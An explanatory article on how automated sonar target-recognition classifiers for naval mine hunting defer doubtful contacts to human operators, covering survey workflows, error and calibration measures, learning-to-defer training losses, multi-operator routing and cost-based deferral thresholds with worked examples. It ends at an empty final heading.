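# When automated classifiers hand cases to a human operator, and how reliable the arrangement is

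## How a classifier and an operator share the work

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to a class, such as tumour or healthy tissue, acceptable or forbidden post, mine or clutter. Some classifiers decide only some of their cases and leave the rest to a human operator, which computer scientists call deferral. The program computes a deferral score for each case and hands the case to the operator when the score crosses a preset deferral threshold. Versions of deferral exist in medical imaging and content moderation, and it is an obvious candidate for the naval search for mines on the seabed.

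Sharing work between a classifier and an operator is difficult in mine hunting. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) point out in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* that sonar surveys produce so much imagery that inspecting it by hand is costly. Few of the objects that look like mines are mines, but a single missed mine can sink a ship. The operator is also often out of contact with the vehicle when a doubtful object appears.

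### One survey, from launch to return

A survey begins with an autonomous underwater vehicle, an untethered robot usually shaped like a torpedo, running long parallel lines over the search area. *Advanced Autonomy for UUV-Based Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Todd, Rodriguez-Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes one such run by a US Navy laboratory. The lines were 600 metres long and 60 metres apart, and the vehicle travelled five metres above a muddy, rocky bottom, looking for a long cable-like object and small objects near it.

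The vehicle's sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides and records the echoes. Sidescan sonar, the older technique, turns each pulse into a thin strip of image and stacks the strips as the vehicle moves. An object on the bottom shows up as a bright highlight with a dark shadow behind it, where it blocks the sound. Sidescan leaves a blind strip directly beneath the vehicle, called the nadir gap. Higher frequencies give finer detail but do not reach as far (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*). Sidescan's resolution along the direction of travel is poor and depends on range (Midtgaard, *Automated change detection in streaming SAS imagery*). Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) combines the overlapping echoes of many successive pulses, as if the vehicle carried a much longer sonar. The image then has the same resolution near and far. *Enabling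 Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) credits this with a drastic improvement in automatic detection.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software then processes the image. In the system of Todd and colleagues, it first evens out the brightness and crops away the unusable parts. A detector then scans the whole image, comparing the brightness of a small patch with that of the ring around it. It marks a contact wherever the two differ enough. This test is deliberately crude so that it needs little enough computation to run on every pixel, and it picks out compact bright spots regardless of their exact shape. Only the contacts go on to the slower steps, in which the software reduces each small image to a list of numbers and a classifier labels it as an object of interest or not. A human typically does the identification, which means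 establishing what the object is.

A vehicle often images the same object more than once, so a further program merges repeated detections. Dugelay and colleagues give an example in which thirteen detections merge into six contacts, four of them real targets. They also note that a target can be lost before any person sees it, either because the ATR fails to detect it or because the ATR scores it below the acceptance threshold.

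The first of these losses can be large. Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22*, report on NATO sea trials off Portugal in September 2022, where the existing detector found 28 percent of the targets. A newer program that detects and classifies in one step found 56 percent with a score above 0.5, but it ran offline because the vehicle's processor was too slow to run it in real time. A deferral rule cannot help with a mine that was never detected as a contact, so everything below concerns only the contacts that were detected.

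### Why the operator's answer comes late

Water absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle cannot use GPS or an ordinary data link. Sound travels well underwater, but an acoustic link carries far less data than radio. During the Portuguese trials, one vehicle did report its status, location and possible detections to a command system on the surface. A position and a score fit into a short message, but an operator judging a doubtful contact wants the sonar image, which is much larger.

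So the operator usually can't see the image until the vehicle surfaces or returns. *Knifefish UUV* (2019), a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a mine-hunting vehicle whose satellite modem works only at the surface. The analysis software processes the sonar data after the crew recovers the vehicle, and in the tests near Boston harbour, hardware and software faults delayed even that analysis. In the traditional routine that Todd and colleagues describe, people and computers study the data from the first trip, and then a vehicle goes out again for a better picture. Navigation errors build up under water, so the vehicle may not find the contact at the position recorded on the first trip.

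Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), a press release from a commercial survey company, describes vehicles that run the ATR on board after each survey line, surface, and send the contacts ashore with their sidescan images. The company says the whole process typically takes under five minutes, compared with days to months for the usual workflow. The claimed time depends on the vehicle being free to surface between lines.

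### Deferral, full review and supervision

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that differ a good deal in who looks at what.

Under deferral, the classifier's decision stands unchecked for most contacts, and the operator sees only the rest. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement aboard a hypothetical submarine. Software labels the vessels in the periscope image, and a warning appears on the officer's screen when the classifier needs support. The officer can still see the whole panorama, so this is not pure deferral. Moore and colleagues count every score above their decision threshold as a target and every other score as a non-target. An ordinary threshold like this is not deferral either, because it leaves no middle band of scores for a person to decide.

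Under full review, the operator looks at everything and uses the classifier's marks as an aid. SeeByte, which supplies several navies, presents its software on its *ATR System* product page as an aid to analysis after the mission. In *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020), the operator labels every image alongside the ATR, and those labels are also used to retrain it. However, a review can be less complete than it seems. Bedrock's analysts accept, reject or annotate the contacts that the vehicle sends, and this quick check could miss an object that the model never marked.

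Under supervision, the machine works by itself while a person watches and steps in when they choose. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Demos Autonomous Mine Hunting Approach* reports that a US Navy official described a demonstration in these terms, in which a system detected and engaged a mine in a single trip. The Portuguese trials came close to this arrangement, with two vehicles handling the steps from survey to identification and reporting to a surface command system.

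The arrangements differ in which of the classifier's mistakes an operator can catch. An operator who reviews every image can catch a mistake that the classifier made with high confidence. Under deferral that mistake never reaches the operator, and under supervision it is caught only if somebody happens to look. Evidence that one arrangement works is therefore weak evidence that the others do, and most of the naval evidence concerns arrangements other than deferral. Neither the vehicle of Todd and colleagues nor those of Pailhas and colleagues singled out doubtful contacts for a person to decide.

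### A thousand contacts

An invented example illustrates the terms used to measure deferral. A survey yields 1,000 contacts, of which 50 are mines and 950 are clutter (rocks, debris, old fishing gear). In the first column, the classifier decides every contact. In the others, it defers the 100 contacts it is least confident about.

| | Classifier decides all 1,000 | Classifier decides 900 | Operator decides 100 | The 900 and the 100 together |
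|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines / clutter | 50 / 950 | 35 / 865 | 15 / 85 | 50 / 950 |
| Coverage | 100% | 90% | – | 90% |
| Misses | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 60 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Error rate | 7.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Classifier's mean stated confidence | 95.1% | 99.0% | – | – |
| Share of decisions that are right | 93.0% | 97.2% | 88.0% | 96.3% |

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides by itself, and here it falls from 100 to 90 percent. Full review has a coverage of zero, since a person decides every case. (Mine hunters also use the word for the area of seabed a sensor searches, as when *Automatic target recognition for mine countermeasure missions* contrasts sensors with high and low coverage.)

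The decision-maker can miss a real target by calling it harmless, or raise a false alarm by calling a harmless object a target. Deferral cuts misses from 10 to 6 and false alarms from 60 to 31.

Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the classifier decides by itself. It drops from 70 errors in 1,000, or 7.0 percent, to 25 in 900, or 2.8 percent. That is a flattering number to quote alone, because it leaves out whatever happens to the other 100 contacts. The error rate of the whole arrangement is

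$$E = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

where $c$ is coverage, $r$ is selective risk and $h$ is the operator's error rate on the deferred contacts. With the table's values this gives 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.7%.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the contacts to which it gives a 90 percent chance of being a mine are mines. The table gives a rougher check, comparing average confidence with the share of right answers. Over all 1,000 contacts, the classifier overstates its accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Deferral reduces the gap to 1.8 points without improving the classifier's calibration. The scores don't change, and the gap shrinks only because deferral removes 100 contacts on which the overstatement was larger (60 percent stated, 55 percent right). The average gap can also be small because overconfidence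 on some contacts cancels underconfidence on others.

Poor calibration is a current problem in sonar work. Moore and colleagues had far more non-targets than targets to train on, many of them easy, so they used focal loss, a training method that gives easy examples less weight. They note that classifiers trained this way can be poorly calibrated, so they do not treat a score of 0.5 as the natural dividing line between target and non-target. Such scores may still rank the contacts usefully, which is enough for deferring the 100 least certain ones, but a rule such as "defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 percent" needs calibrated scores.

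### What deferral depends on

The improvement in the table is real only because three things hold, and each of them can fail.

The score has to pick out the classifier's errors. On the 100 deferred contacts, the classifier would have made 45 of its 70 mistakes (6 misses and 39 false alarms). If the 100 had been chosen at random, they would have contained about 7 mistakes, and selective risk would have stayed at 7.0 percent. An operator who still got 12 of them wrong would then have raised the total from 70 errors to 75. There is some evidence that sonar software can identify contacts it is likely to misclassify. Pailhas and colleagues added an estimate of image quality to their classifier. Discarding the contacts that came from poor images removed about 20 percent of the false alarms but slightly lowered the probability of classifying real targets correctly. That drop is a reason to pass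 such contacts to an operator instead of discarding them, although the trial did not test this.

The operator has to do better than the classifier on the cases handed over, and good performance on average contacts is not enough. In the table, the operator makes 12 errors on these cases where the classifier would have made 45. If the operator also made 45, handing the cases over would not reduce the total number of errors, even though selective risk would still be 2.8 percent. The kind of error matters too. If the operator's 12 errors were 8 misses and 4 false alarms, the overall error rate would still be 3.7 percent, but the classifier and operator together would miss 12 mines, 2 more than the classifier alone.

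I would not assume, without a test, that a trained operator does better than a classifier on hard sonar cases. A contact is often doubtful because the image is bad, and the operator gets the same image. Todd and colleagues note that thin cables can be difficult to find in a SAS image even by eye. Taking another image may help more than having an operator review the first. In their trial, the vehicle left its track by itself when it found a small object, circled the object to make a higher-resolution image, and then carried the imagery to where an operator could receive it.

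The operator's answer also has to arrive in time to be useful. The main delay is usually the wait for the vehicle to surface, not the operator's working time. De Bodinat and colleagues estimate that an experienced operator needs 10 seconds to label a sonar image, or between 8 and 35 minutes for a mission of 50 to 200 images. At that pace, 100 deferred contacts would take about 17 minutes and all 1,000 nearly three hours. A wait of some hours may be harmless if the question is whether ships may use a channel tomorrow, but the arrangement does not work if the vehicle must decide within minutes whether to turn back for another look.

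Developers have responded partly by asking less of the operator during the mission. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes methods designed for vehicles with little or no communication. The software inserts simulated objects into the sonar image, counts how many the ATR finds, and sends the vehicle back at the end of the mission to the areas where the ATR found few. The US Navy is also working to make its vehicles more independent. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, for fiscal year 2025, lists communications range and post-mission analysis among the things the Navy is still improving. ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Navy has awarded a contract of nearly $100 million for software to teach undersea vehicles to find mines, amid an effort to find Iranian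 mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis* reports that Navy officers want vehicles that can identify a mine without consulting headquarters.

A vehicle that cannot wait for the operator needs a default for the contacts it has deferred, and that default can undo the benefit of deferring them. In the survey in the table, if the operator never answers and the vehicle treats all 100 deferred contacts as clutter, it misses 19 mines, compared with 10 for the classifier alone. If it treats them all as mines, it misses only 4, but false alarms rise from 60 to 106.

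## Choosing which cases to defer

In the thousand-contact example, deferral worked because the 100 contacts sent to the operator included 45 of the classifier's 70 errors. A real system has to find contacts the classifier is likely to get wrong without knowing which answers are wrong. It computes a deferral score from something it can measure, such as the classifier's output, the image's resemblance to earlier images, or the roughness of the seabed. Each score catches some kinds of error and misses others, and none accounts for the operator's accuracy. Learning to defer, a family of training methods, adds an estimate of how likely the operator is to be right.

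### Scores from the classifier and its training data

The simplest deferral score is the classifier's highest class probability. If a classifier gives a contact 0.55 for mine and 0.45 for clutter, the score is 0.55, and a system with a threshold of 0.80 defers the contact. This works well for contacts that resemble both classes, such as a boulder about the size and shape of a mine, but badly for objects that resemble neither. The classifier has to divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it can label an unfamiliar object as clutter with a probability of 0.99.

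Disagreement among several models can expose some of those errors. The developer trains, say, five classifiers on the same data from different random starting points and measures how far their outputs differ on each contact. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several models by running a single network many times with a different random part switched off each time. With either method, the outputs tend to differ when the training data contain too few similar examples to settle the answer. But models trained on the same images share the same gaps, so if the training set held no half-buried mines, all five may call one a rock. Measuring disagreement also misses the ambiguous boulder, since five models that all give it 0.50 agree perfectly. Five networks also need about five times the computation of one, which is already difficult to run on the vehicles' processors.

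A third approach measures how far a contact lies from the training data, usually by comparing lists of numbers that the network computes from the images. One version, the trust score, divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. A low ratio is a reason to defer even when the class probability is high. If the numbers mostly describe the brightness of the highlight and the length of the shadow, this approach can fail to defer a new type of mine, because one with an ordinary highlight and shadow lies close to familiar clutter. The opposite failure happens when a vehicle moves to a new kind of seabed. Every contact is then far from the training data, so the operator receives nearly all of them, including many that the classifier still gets right.

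### Failure to match a stored example

An ordinary classifier cannot label a case "none of these". In *External-Memory Networks for Low-Shot Learning of Targets in Forward-Looking-Sonar Imagery*, Sledge, Toole and colleagues (2021) built one that can. Forward-looking sonar images the scene ahead of the vehicle and can follow moving objects, which sidescan sonar handles poorly.

Their system runs a network that separates target-like regions from the seafloor and draws a box around each. A second network turns the contents of each box into a short list of features. The system compares this list with those of labelled examples, which are stored in an external memory separate from the network's weights. Earlier memory networks compared entries using a fixed formula, which works only if the classes separate neatly. Sledge and colleagues instead trained another network to judge similarity and found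 that this helped noticeably. The last layer, called OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class. When nothing in memory is a good match, the system outputs "unknown" and a person can label the region.

With ten to thirty examples per class, the system performed about as well as conventional networks trained on hundreds. This is useful for mines because images of any one type are scarce. But the result depends on the first step, isolating the targets. Where the system did this poorly, the seafloor added too much variation for so few examples to cover.

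Using "unknown" as a deferral score suits object types that are missing from memory, but it fails when a new object matches the wrong entry. The test scenes included a car tyre, for example, and a mine that looks enough like the stored tyre will be labelled a tyre without any prompt to the operator. Sledge and colleagues also have the operator supply occasional labels for new classes, which is less demanding than deciding what a contact is in time for the mission to use the answer.

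### Difficulty of the seabed

A system can also divide the work between the classifier and the operator by location. Rocks and sand ripples produce their own highlights and shadows, so contacts among them are harder to judge than contacts on flat sand. One way to map this difficulty is to measure lacunarity, which is how much pixel brightness varies across a patch of the image.

Lopera Tellez and Papili (2017), in *Sea-floor characterization related to object-detection performance of sonar systems*, tested lacunarity maps on an area between two sandbanks off Belgium, where exercise mines and harmless objects lay on the bottom. Across three synthetic aperture sonars, they found that the difficulty of detecting a target was related to the character of the seabed. Lopera Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, then used such a map to divide images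 from real mine countermeasures exercises in the area between human operators and a computer. She concluded that the operator was useful in the process and that the algorithms could extend and complement human performance. In a follow-up, *Underwater threat recognition* (2019), she tested several divisions that also considered image resolution, with pixel sizes of up to 5 cm, 5 to 10 cm, and more than 10 cm.

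This is the closest naval work to deferral. The map exists before anyone has classified a contact, so a planner can use it to estimate how much operator time a survey will need. But the trials cover only one area, chosen because its physical characteristics stay stable. The score is also coarse, because every contact on the same patch of seabed gets the same value. An obvious crab pot among ripples therefore goes to the operator, while a well-disguised mine on flat sand does not. A rough seabed also makes the image harder for the operator to read, so difficulty alone is not enough to determine whether the classifier or the operator should decide.

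### The rule behind learning to defer

Learning to defer treats the classifier and the operator as one system and trains it to make as few errors as possible in total. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the formulation that most later work builds on. Let $x$ be the image of a contact, $y$ its true class and $m$ the operator's answer. The classifier $f$ assigns the class $f(x)$. The deferral rule $d$ gives $d(x)=1$ if the contact goes to the operator and $d(x)=0$ if it does not. The joint loss is

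$$L(f,d)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[d(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[d(x)=1]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all contacts and answers. The first product counts the classifier's errors on the contacts it keeps. The second counts the operator's errors on the contacts it passes on. Together they give the overall error rate, the figure that came to 3.7 percent in the thousand-contact example.

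For any single contact, the way to minimise this loss is to let whoever is more likely to be right decide. So the optimal rule defers when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the operator's probability of being right on contacts like this one, and the right side is the classifier's highest class probability. If the operator were equally accurate on every contact, the left side would be constant and a plain confidence threshold would be optimal, so learning to defer is worthwhile only because operators are more accurate on some contacts than on others.

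In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a blurred contact a 70% chance of being a mine. The operator sees the same blurred image and is right about such contacts only 60% of the time. A second contact looks like a fish trap, and the classifier is 90% sure it is clutter. The operator has a chart of the local fishing grounds and is right about such contacts 97% of the time.

| | Blurred contact | Fish-trap contact |
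|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability of mine / clutter | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| Operator's probability of being right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Chance of error if the classifier decides | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of error if the operator decides | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Optimal decision | keep automatic | defer |

A threshold of 0.80 on the classifier's confidence does the reverse, deferring the blurred contacts and leaving the fish traps to the classifier. Over 100 contacts of each kind, the operator makes 40 errors on the blurred contacts and the classifier makes 10 on the fish traps. The total is 50, compared with 40 for the classifier alone and 33 for the optimal rule. No other threshold matches the optimal rule, because any threshold high enough to defer the fish traps also defers the blurred contacts.

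The example assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows the two errors to be weighted differently, which would change the comparison. If the classifier had been 0.70 sure that the blurred contact was clutter, the rule as written would still leave the decision to the classifier, but I doubt any navy would sail over a contact with a 30 percent chance of being a mine.

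### The softmax surrogate, term by term

A network learns by small adjustments that follow the slope of the loss. The joint loss has no useful slope because it stays flat until a decision changes, then jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions as the minimum of the joint loss.

They give the network one extra output. A classifier for mines and clutter then produces three scores, $g_{\text{mine}}$, $g_{\text{clutter}}$ and $g_{\text{defer}}$. The softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1:

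$$q_k=\frac{e^{g_k}}{e^{g_{\text{mine}}}+e^{g_{\text{clutter}}}+e^{g_{\text{defer}}}}$$

For one training contact with true class $y$ and operator's answer $m$, the surrogate loss is

$$\ell=-\log q_y\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classifier training. It applies to every contact and shrinks as the share of the true class grows. The second term applies only if the operator was right, and it shrinks as the deferral share grows. The shares add up to 1, so when the operator was wrong, raising the share of the true class pushes the deferral share down. When the operator was right, lowering one term can raise the other, and the outcome depends on their balance over many similar contacts.

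With enough data and a flexible enough network, the share of each class approaches its true probability divided by $1+P$, where $P$ is the operator's probability of being right, and the deferral share approaches $P/(1+P)$. For the blurred contact, $1+P$ is 1.60, so the shares are 0.44 for mine, 0.19 for clutter and 0.38 for deferral. Mine has the largest share, so the classifier labels the contact. For the fish trap, $1+P$ is 1.97, clutter gets 0.46 and deferral gets 0.49, so the operator decides. Choosing the largest share agrees with the optimal rule because dividing all three numbers by the same amount doesn't change their order.

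Mozannar and Sontag also describe a version that multiplies the first term by a weight $\alpha$ whenever the operator was right. A weight below 1 makes training focus less on contacts that the operator classifies correctly and more on the rest. But if a mine-hunting vehicle loses its link to the operator and the classifier has to decide everything, the classifier will be weakest on the contacts that it learned to leave to the operator.

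### Is joint training worth it?

A more obvious method is to train the classifier by itself, train a second model to predict whether the operator will be right, and compare the two probabilities. This also approaches the optimal rule as data accumulate, but the classifier has no way to adapt to the operator.

Adapting matters most when the classifier is too simple for the whole task. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 artificial problems, each with two groups of cases and an operator who did as well as possible on one of them. The classifier could draw only a straight boundary. Joint training with $\alpha=0$ beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average, because the classifier could concentrate on the group the operator handled badly. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched the separate method.

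On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, joint training was more accurate than the separate method by about one point on average with simulated operators. The gain was larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 62.3 percent for the separate method.

A test with answers sampled from real people's labels of the same photographs is more informative. The annotators alone were right 95.2 percent of the time. The combined accuracy of people and classifier was 96.3 percent with joint training and 95.1 percent with the separate method. But the jointly trained system classified only 52 percent of the images itself, compared with 79 percent for the separate method, so part of the improvement may come from giving people more than twice as many images to label.

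On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, with simulated moderators, the two methods performed almost equally well. Mozannar and Sontag also compared how often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both groups, but it rose to 0.45 when the separate method combined the two. A rule that minimises total errors can leave one group of cases with a much higher error rate. In a sonar system, that group could be cases involving a particular seabed or type of mine. Developers should check the errors for each group as well as the total.

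### The data the method needs

Each training example consists of the image, its true class, and the operator's answer. The true class must come from a source other than the operator. If the operator's labels served as the truth, as they did when de Bodinat and colleagues retrained their classifier, the operator would be right on every training contact by definition, and the method would learn to defer everything. Exercises with planted targets avoid this problem, as do contacts that a diver or camera later identified.

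Deferral also needs more data than a confidence threshold, because the system has to learn about both the classifier and the operator. If 30 confirmed contacts resemble the fish trap, an operator who is right 97 percent of the time would make about one error on them, and one who is right 90 percent of the time would make about three. Thirty contacts are too few to reliably tell these two operators apart, yet the difference in their accuracy determines whether the operator or the classifier should decide.

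The operator does not have to label every case. In the experiment with real annotators, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images but not for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether a person would err, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. This works because the surrogate uses only whether the operator was right, not which wrong answer they gave. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports a later method by Nguyen and colleagues that estimates the missing answers during training. The paper itself proposes using conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible classes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency.

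All of these methods assume that the operator's accuracy is fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) relaxes this assumption.

### Repairs for poor calibration and underfitting

The softmax surrogate can give the right decision but a useless estimate of $P$, the operator's probability of being right. In a perfectly trained network, the deferral share $s$ equals $P/(1+P)$, so $P=s/(1-s)$ and $s$ never exceeds one half. A real network can produce a share of 0.6, which implies that $P$ is 1.5. Any rule that weighs the operator's accuracy against a cost therefore needs a better estimate of $P$.

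*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs for whether the contact is a mine, whether it is clutter, and whether the operator will be right. Each output is a probability between 0 and 1, so the impossible values disappear. However, the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also caution that one-vs-all training might falter when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than the others, and mine hunting has both problems.

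*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the fault to the symmetry of the loss, which treats deferral as just another class. A contact cannot be both a mine and clutter, but it can be a mine that the operator identifies correctly. The paper's asymmetric loss retains the softmax for the classes and keeps its estimates of the operator's accuracy between 0 and 1.

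Underfitting is a separate weakness, in which the classifier fails to learn patterns in the training data. With a single operator, it appears when the loss penalises each consultation. The penalty adds a term that pulls the class probabilities closer together, so the right class stands out less. This effect grows with the number of classes, so a classifier that separates only mines from clutter should be affected less than one with a hundred classes. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies from earlier work, a correction after training and a loss that removes the extra term during training.

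Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that many surrogates lack a theoretical guarantee, called realizable consistency, for networks of limited size. Without it, minimising the surrogate might not find a classifier and deferral rule that make no errors, even if the network can represent them.

The rarity of mines needs a separate correction, which usually gives extra weight to errors on the rare class. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, argue that this suits deferral poorly, because the loss already assigns each expert a penalty that varies from case to case, and the correction would add another. They work on two-stage deferral, in which the classifier is fixed and only the deferral rule is learned. A navy that buys its classifier from a supplier would probably have to work this way. It would lose the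 benefit of adapting the classifier to the operator, but it would keep a classifier trained on all the contacts, which is safer when the operator may be unreachable.

### Several operators

With several operators, the optimal rule compares the highest class probability with the accuracy of the best operator for that contact. In theory, adding operators can then only help, but Liu and colleagues found that in practice it can make the whole system worse.

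The surrogate causes this because its standard extension adds a deferral term for every operator who was right, which increases the divisor from $1+P$ to 1 plus the sum of the operators' accuracies. In the blurred contact, "mine" leads "clutter" by 0.25 with one operator. With four operators who are each right 0.60 of the time, the divisor is 3.40 and the lead shrinks to 0.12. The order is still correct, but it is harder for a network to learn from limited data.

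The standard softmax method's error on MiceBone, an image dataset, rose from 15.2 to 16.7 percent as the number of human annotators increased from two to eight. Liu and colleagues' alternative, PiCCE, rewards only the correct operator with the highest current score in each training case, and its error fell from 15.2 to 13.4 percent. On a second dataset, Chaoyang, both methods' errors rose, PiCCE's from 1.2 to 2.0 percent and the standard method's from 1.3 to 3.4 percent. With only two annotators, the methods were almost equal on both datasets, so a ship with two sonar operators on watch has little to gain from PiCCE.

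Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE puts specialists at a disadvantage. When two operators are both right, training raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the other's, so the gap keeps growing. In an artificial test, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on the cases that several operators could handle, even though that specialist was the better choice. Their own method uses a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each operator, so no operator's score affects another's.

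On CIFAR-10, with 32 simulated operators whose skills overlapped heavily, the separated method reached 91.9 percent accuracy, compared with 90.8 for the classifier alone, 85.9 for PiCCE and 78.3 for the asymmetric loss of Cao and colleagues. PiCCE and the asymmetric loss, both published repairs, thus did worse than no deferral at all. The overlap was deliberate and is hard on the older methods, and the separated method beat the classifier alone by only about one point. Still, any deferral method should be compared with the classifier alone.

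Always choosing the best operator also concentrates the work on one person. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) studied the related task of deciding which medical experts to ask for labels as cases arrive. Greedy selection, which always picks the experts who currently look best, produced the most unequal workloads. A method that kept trying other experts spread the work more evenly in settings where some experts were rarely available. Operators also change from shift to shift, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a changing pool of experts.

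For sonar, what the operator sees may matter more. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and an extra source of information for that expert, before it has seen what the source contains. Extra information is worth getting when the expected drop in errors exceeds the penalty for getting it. The experiments include fact-checking, with retrieved passages as the extra information, but the same calculation applies to a second pass over a contact. Suppose a closer image would raise the operator's accuracy on the blurred contact from 0.60 to 0.95, and the detour carries a penalty equal to 0.10 of an error. The expected loss is then 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, half the 0.30 from leaving the contact to the classifier, so the vehicle should turn back for the image and let the operator decide.

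## Setting the deferral threshold

A developer can set the threshold for a deferral score based on how harmful each possible error would be, the maximum error rate allowed for automatic decisions, or the number of cases the operator has time to review. These criteria can give very different thresholds for the same classifier, and sometimes no threshold satisfies all three.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the cost-based threshold in 1957, for character recognition, and returned to it in 1970. Suppose that a wrong automatic decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing a case to a person costs $D$, which covers the person's time and any delay. The person is always right. A classifier that decides the case itself picks the likeliest class, and its expected cost is the probability that this class is wrong. Deferral is at least as cheap when

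$$1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)\;\geq\;D$$

For two classes, with $p$ as the probability of a mine, this means deferring whenever $D\leq p\leq 1-D$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in this form. If $D$ is 0.2, the operator gets every contact with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. If $D$ is above 0.5, the operator gets none, because the more likely of two classes always has at least a 0.5 probability of being correct.

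The cost of deferral can also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate $D$ for each input. A contact that the operator can judge from the existing image would have a lower $D$ than one that needs a second pass by the vehicle.

### When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm

Chow's simple rule treats a missed mine and a false alarm as equally bad. In a more realistic (but still invented) example, a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of 0.2. If $p$ is the probability that a contact is a mine, calling it clutter has an expected loss of $100p$, and calling it a mine has an expected loss of $1-p$. With a perfect operator, deferral has a loss of 0.2 whatever $p$ is, so it is the best choice when $p$ is between 0.002 and 0.8.

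A real operator also makes mistakes. Suppose the operator misses 10 percent of the mines and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the clutter. The expected cost of deferral becomes

$$0.2+0.10\times 100p+0.05\,(1-p)=0.25+9.95p$$

Setting this equal to $100p$ gives a lower limit of about 0.0028, and setting it equal to $1-p$ gives an upper limit of about 0.068.

| Probability of a mine | Call it clutter | Call it a mine | Defer to a perfect operator | Defer to the fallible operator |
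|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **0.10** | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 | **0.35** |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.75** |
| 0.20 | 20.00 | **0.80** | 0.20 | 2.24 |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | **0.50** | 0.20 | 5.23 |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | **0.10** | 0.20 | 9.21 |

Bold marks the cheapest choice when the only operator available is the fallible one.

The lower limit hardly moves because the operator catches nine in ten mines, and calling the contact clutter would miss them all. The upper limit falls sharply because calling the contact a mine never misses one. Asking the operator there may avoid a false alarm, which costs 1, but it adds a 10 percent chance of dismissing a real mine, which costs 100. At $p=0.5$, the operator would have to miss fewer than about one mine in 180 to be worth asking. With the other numbers unchanged, an operator who misses 1 percent of mines is worth asking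 up to $p=0.38$, and one who misses 20 percent only up to 0.036.

So even a contact with a 50% chance of being a mine should not go to this operator for a final decision. The operator can still look at it, for example to plan the vehicle's next pass, as long as that look alone cannot clear the contact. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise derives break-even thresholds for deferral from a cost structure that includes the cost of human review and the human error rate.

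### What the cost calculation assumes

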